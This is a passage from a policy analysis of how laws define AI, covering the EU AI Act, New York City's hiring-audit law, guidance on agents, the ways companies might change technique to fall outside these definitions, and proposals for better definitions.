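With p = 1%, a single attempt will usually fail, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%, with no further training by the developer. Without the checker, the user would have 300 candidate proofs and no reliable way to pick out a correct one. Real attempts often repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and extra attempts don't help if the model can't find the proof at all.

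Training compute is also a weak measure of how much a model has changed. Sun and colleagues report that, under the Commission's guideline, a modification may create a new general-purpose model if it uses a third of the original training compute. Connecting a model to a solver uses no training compute, so it falls below this threshold. Sun and colleagues add that even light retraining can get around a model's safety guardrails, while much heavier retraining may change its behaviour less. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new data, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

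Training compute is still a useful first filter, since an agent needs a capable model to make good use of tools. Under Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". But the Commission must decide this separately for each model, and a law that relies only on a compute threshold has no way to cover models below it.

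### Official guidance on agents

The EU's voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk that developers of the most advanced models should consider. The safeguards it recommends include filtering inputs and outputs and releasing access gradually, which Sun and colleagues classify as parts of the system rather than the model. The code is for model developers, so it doesn't allocate duties between a benefits agency and the supplier of its rule engine.

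Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives more practical advice to organisations that use agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data and requiring a person's approval at set checkpoints. In the benefits chain, a natural checkpoint would be just before the agent writes to the database. The framework is voluntary, and its advice works just as well when the tool is conventional software.

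In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents, and announced an initiative on agent standards the following month. These early steps towards standards did not allocate legal responsibility. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. A British benefits agency couldn't blame the agent for a wrong income figure, and data protection law would cover the rule engine too.

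EU guidance on high-risk systems is the most relevant to the benefits chain, but it is incomplete. The European Commission's page for the draft gives its publication date as 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft mentions agents only briefly, stating that linked AI systems count as one system and that a narrow task inside such a system doesn't qualify for an exemption. It does not say whether a conventional tool becomes part of the system when an agent calls it, or who is responsible if the agent chooses the tool on its own.

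The Commission has promised separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, EOC's copy of the Commission's notice. Both could settle questions about the benefits chain, such as whether the agency becomes the provider when it connects the agent to a rule engine it already owns.

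## Which definitions can be avoided by changing the technique?

The vendor of the benefits agent could probably avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties by removing the language model and the solver. Claimants would type their age and weekly income into a form, and the hand-written rule engine would process the claim. This might be a better product, because no program could misread a letter. Changing the technique is a problem only when it changes the software's legal status but not its decisions or risks.

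Companies can try to avoid a legal definition of AI in five main ways. They can use a simpler model, convert a learned model into fixed rules, call the product deterministic, rely on a long-established method, or keep a person nominally in charge. New York City's hiring law provides some evidence of how employers behave, but much of the debate is prediction.

### Simpler models and hand-written rules

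While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, warned that a narrow definition would reward companies for choosing simpler methods, even where machine learning works better. Whether such a switch avoids a definition depends on how far a company simplifies its technique. The White House budget office treats no model as too simple to be AI, so replacing a neural network with logistic regression does not avoid the definition in its memorandum. The same switch might work in the EU, where the status of regression is unsettled.

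Whether an employer can avoid New York City's definition by changing the technique depends on how the word "and" is read. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires that a computer "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and, where there are any, other parameters. An employer could pick all the inputs by hand, let a regression set only the weights, and argue that the system falls outside the definition because "and" requires the computer to do both. But "at least in part" can also apply to the list as a whole, in which case setting the weights would be enough. The department wrote that it had changed this definition to expand its scope, which favours the wider reading.

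Replacing the model with points or simple rules that people choose avoids the definition of AI under all three sets of legal rules. The loss of accuracy may be tiny. On one dataset, Poretschkin's two scorecards ranked borrowers almost equally well, although both used regression to set the weights. Nobody can write rules by hand for recognising faces, but lenders, employers and benefits agencies often decide on a few facts in a file, so this route loses the least accuracy in some of the fields that AI laws treat as most sensitive.

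Regulators need not object to every such switch. A lender that switches to a short table of hand-chosen points has done what legislators wanted if their aim was to let people understand the software that judges them. The switch achieves much less if the aim was to prevent harmful decisions. An employer could use a hand-written rule that deducts 20 points for every gap in a CV, which would disadvantage many women who had taken time off to raise children. Discrimination law would still apply, but New York would not require a bias audit.

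### Turning a learned model into fixed rules

Renda and Engler also feared that developers would train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code. They thought this was easier than it sounds, and it takes almost no work for some models, such as decision trees, which are already lists of conditions.

A lookup table can replace even a neural network if the network's inputs are limited. Suppose the network uses ten facts about an applicant, each sorted into one of five ranges. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations. A programmer can run the network once on each combination and store the answers in a table. The finished program only looks up a row, and it gives every applicant the same result as the network did.

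The wording of the main definitions mostly prevents this. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes rules that come solely from people, and no person chose those ten million answers. Under the Commission's Guidelines, inference during development also counts. New York's test likewise depends on who identified the weights, not on the program's form when it runs. Proving where the finished table came from is harder. Meinel and colleagues warn that excluding rule-based software could allow "regulatory arbitrage" (choosing a form of product to get lighter regulation), especially when the software's rules contain results from statistical or machine learning methods.

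Avoidance is harder to prevent when a person uses the results of data analysis to write the rule. Suppose a regression on past employees gives a degree 19.6 points, and a manager adopts 20 as company policy. She can say that she chose the number, but the regression produced it and she only rounded it. If she had read that graduates stay longer in their jobs and settled on 20 herself, the rule would be hers, even though data influenced her. A law can't treat every rule informed by statistics as machine learning, because legislators also use statistics when they set benefit limits. The classification should depend on whether a program or a person picked the value, which only records from the design process can show.

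New York removed an easy way to avoid its law when it dropped the proposed condition about cross-validation and test data. Epstein Becker Green's *NYC Publishes Final Rules for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* notes this change. Cross-validation means repeatedly fitting a model to part of the data and checking it on the rest. Under the proposal, a developer might have avoided the law by skipping this check, which would have rewarded worse engineering.

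### "Deterministic" products and old methods

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The EU, New York City and US federal definitions of AI don't mention determinism, though vendors may use the word to suggest that a product isn't AI. A trained network with fixed parameters is normally deterministic. A language model's answers vary mainly because the software around it picks each fragment of text partly at random, and developers can make it pick the most likely fragment every time. The label "deterministic" might still mislead a customer who takes it to mean "rule-based". It would be a little more relevant in South Korea, where the science ministry associates AI with unpredictable results.

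Using a long-established method gives a better argument for falling outside the definition, but only in the EU. The Commission suggests in its Guidelines that long use can be a sign of basic data processing, and it places classical heuristics outside the definition. A school authority could therefore argue that the definition does not cover a hand-written search program that allocates pupils. New York's council, by contrast, explicitly included "statistical modeling", a long-established method, in its law.

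Age is a poor test. Trincado Castán traces the first attempt at a neural network to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, so neural networks are older than the expert system MYCIN. The argument is also less secure because the Guidelines don't bind courts.

### A nominal human decision

New York's law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the DCWP rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

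An employer can stay below this threshold and still have the tool's score determine who gets the job. For example, the score could count for 30%, an interview for 35% and references for 35%.

| | Tool | Interview | References | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 75 | 75 | 67.5 |

Candidate A wins even though the interviewer and the referees all preferred B and the tool has less weight than either of the other criteria. The city could argue that the tool overruled the humans, but the employer would reply that nobody had reached a conclusion before adding up the scores. A vendor could also split one score into "skills" and "fit", each worth 30%, next to an interview worth 40%. Under a literal reading, neither score outweighs the interview, though together they count for more than half.

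Human approval at the end of the process doesn't avoid the definition if the tool worked alone at the start. In DCWP's example, an employer needs an audit for a tool that only screens résumés for interviews. A manager who approves every score without considering anything else is also relying solely on the tool, but as with learned rules, this is difficult to prove.

Human review of a tool's output can take the tool outside some laws whatever technique it uses, even if the law covers all software. California's privacy rules exclude tools whose output a qualified employee properly reviews. Colorado's 2026 law is harder to avoid, because it still applies when a person makes the final decision if the output materially influenced that decision. Under the EU AI Act, software can be an AI system even if a person reviews its output.

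| Route | Does it lead out of the EU AI Act? | New York City's hiring law? | Colorado's 2026 law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler learned model | Perhaps, for regression | Probably not | No |
| Hand-written rules | Yes, if they are simple | Yes | Only if the program counts as a "calculator" |
| Learned model converted into rules | Probably not, but hard to prove | Probably not, but hard to prove | As for hand-written rules |
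| "Deterministic" label | No | No | No |
| Long-established method | Perhaps | No | No |
| Nominal human decision | No, though some preparatory tasks have lighter duties | Yes, if the tool has limited weight | Only if its influence is trivial |

### What 391 employers published

New York's law requires a yearly independent audit of each covered tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main figure is the impact ratio:

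impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and may look for discrimination when the ratio is lower. New York sets no minimum and requires only publication.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what an applicant could find. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list that combined companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, leading internship providers, and employers from a pilot search. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and job profiles for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

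| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, and the students didn't apply for any, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. Still, a rate of about 5% for audits is low.

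It doesn't follow that 95% broke the law or had found a way around the definition. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for silence. An employer may:

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool is outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have commissioned an audit and withheld the results;
- have sent its notices privately;
- have published the documents where nobody could find them.

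Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": an outsider can't distinguish an employer that broke the law from one that had no duty.

The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 267 employers with New York jobs had a covered tool. The 14 published audits would mean that 70% complied if 20 employers had one, but only 7% if 200 did. Some of the 14 may not have had a covered tool either, since employers may publish an audit out of caution. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

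Of the 26 firms that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. It is unclear how many of these had no tool, and how many relied on the technical definition or gave their tool too little weight for the law to apply. One firm said it used covered tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. This is a documented case of a company changing its practice because of the law, though it withdrew the tools instead of redesigning them.

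Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent, whatever technique their tools use. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Both findings are consistent with employers publishing mostly good results, but the published figures can't prove it.

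Later searches found more audits but not the missing total. Soon after the law took effect, the trade report *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) found results from five companies, while a pilot search by Wright and colleagues found 14 employers within a month. The gap suggests that the count depends heavily on how hard people look. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) drew on hundreds of hours of searching, which had turned up 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because some tracking software may only store applications.

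### The state comptroller's audit

New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The city relied on complaints, which could hardly work if most callers couldn't reach that department, and many applicants don't know that a tool scored them.

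These findings show weak supervision of employers that accepted that the law applied to them, but they provide little evidence about employers that decided it didn't. The city's promise to interview companies and, where appropriate, ask them to demonstrate their tools is a more useful change for dealing with avoidance. An inspector who sees the weights and how managers use them can test an employer's claim that the law doesn't apply, which nobody can do from a website.

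Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities.

Rewriting a learned model as rules to escape the law is plausible and technically easy, but none of this evidence shows an employer doing it. The studies would probably have missed such a case because they examined what employers published. It is well documented, however, that employers are free to decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

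### Proposals for a better definition

Renda and Engler would start with a broad definition, possibly the OECD's. They argue that without an explanation, a linear regression is as opaque to a person as a neural network, and that an error in someone's data can hurt them in even the most basic automated process. A broad definition also removes the incentive to change technique to avoid the definition. They tell critics who fear over-regulation that calling software AI doesn't by itself create heavy duties, because those depend on risk. Under their proposal, the EU's AI Office would then work with regulators in each sector to specify which techniques and applications are high-risk in that sector.

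This second step could bring the avoidance problem back. If regulators decided that only neural networks were high-risk in lending, lenders would have a reason to switch to another technique. Lawmakers can also reuse a broad definition in laws that don't filter by risk. Trincado Castán's example is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which used the AI Act's definition for a different purpose.

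Many companies and trade associations wanted a narrower definition that spares ordinary software. According to Trincado Castán, supporters of such a definition argue that learned systems create new problems of opacity and unpredictability, and that authorities can supervise fewer products more thoroughly. They add that unnecessary compliance costs would hurt small software firms most, and that sectors such as finance already have strict rules. Supporters also appeal to technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technology over another. They think this principle allows different rules for technologies with different risks, so burdening simple software unnecessarily would violate it.

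This argument is good for risks that come from learning but much weaker for wrong decisions, since Robodebt's came from nothing more complex than a division by 26. A narrow definition also leaves companies free to make the same decisions with hand-written rules.

Trincado Castán cites a comment in which the European AI Forum suggested adding a clause for software with effects equivalent to those of AI. A court could then treat the ten-million-row table like the network it came from, without asking who wrote it. But a hand-written benefits engine can also affect claimants in the same way as a learned one, and if the clause covers that engine too, it makes a narrow definition broad.

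Under Schuett's plan to replace the word "AI" with narrower elements, legislators would have to say which risk worries them, and nobody would have to argue about whether a chess program is intelligent. But legislators would need a separate definition for each risk. His example of police facial recognition based on supervised learning shows that if a definition names a technique, developers can still avoid it, in this case by switching to another kind of training. Removing the supervised learning element would prevent this.

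Wright and colleagues propose something similar for hiring. Their law would cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a simplified score or ranking, however its developers built it and however the employer claims to use it. This would close all five routes within hiring and give applicants the same protection wherever employers use the same tool. It would also cover a shop owner's spreadsheet that adds up two test marks. A bias audit makes little sense for a shop with six applicants, so the law would need an exemption for small employers.

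According to Sun and colleagues, Tomić and Štimac consider the EU definition too conceptual to apply and identify three features that every AI system has: decision models, data and an interface. An inspector can look for these without settling what "infer" means. But the benefits engine also has data and an interface, so its classification depends on whether its rules are a decision model. If they are, payroll software probably qualifies as AI too. If they aren't, the test still relies on the disputed distinction between learned and hand-written rules.

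Converting a network into a table wouldn't avoid the test that Meinel and colleagues prefer, limited controllability, because a table with ten million rows is no easier to control than the original network. A company that reduced the network to ten readable rules might deserve different treatment. However, someone has to specify whose control counts. A bank can easily change a scorecard's points, but the borrower can't. If the bank's control is enough to exempt the scorecard, companies could also claim an exemption by pointing to a human supervisor who never intervenes.

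### What each proposal would wrongly include or miss

Whether a definition wrongly includes or excludes a system depends on the law's aim. Suppose the aim is to ensure that someone tests software before it affects people's money, health or jobs. The law should then cover the benefits engine, the medical expert system and the credit scorecard, but not a chess game or a proof checker for mathematics. The table applies the proposals to the six test systems in their usual uses, and Wright and colleagues' idea is extended from job seekers to people in general. Schuett's approach has no row because its result depends on the law in question.

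| Proposal | Benefits engine | Expert system | Chess program | Solver / proof checker | Credit scorecard | Language model with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes / unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning only | No | No | No | No / no | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning plus equivalent effects | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear / probably not | Yes | Yes |
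| Any score or ranking of people | Probably | Probably | No | No / no | Yes | No, if it only proves theorems |
| Decision model, data and interface | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Probably / unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Limited controllability | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear / probably not | Unclear | Yes |

Each proposal also leaves different routes open and makes different mistakes.

| Proposal | Main route left open | Wrongly included | Wrongly missed |
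|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Changing technique, if regulators later list techniques | Chess games and proof tools, though usually with light duties | Few systems |
| Machine learning only | Hand-written rules | Learned tools with trivial uses, such as spam filters | The benefits engine and the expert system |
| Machine learning plus equivalent effects | Disputes over what is "equivalent" | Some harmless rule-based tools | Harmful rules with no learned counterpart to compare |
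| Any score or ranking of people | None of the five | Small spreadsheets that add up marks | Software that harms people without scoring them |
| Decision model, data and interface | Hand-written rules, if they aren't a "decision model" | Payroll software, if they are | The benefits engine, if they aren't |
| Limited controllability | A human supervisor in name only | Opaque software with trivial uses | Short, harmful rules such as Robodebt's formula |

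The test based on scoring people does best by this measure, partly because the chosen aim is about decisions. It would work badly in a law against faked videos or dangerous capabilities, because neither involves scoring people. A legislature that also wants to regulate those needs a second definition, which can reasonably name machine learning where the risks come from training.
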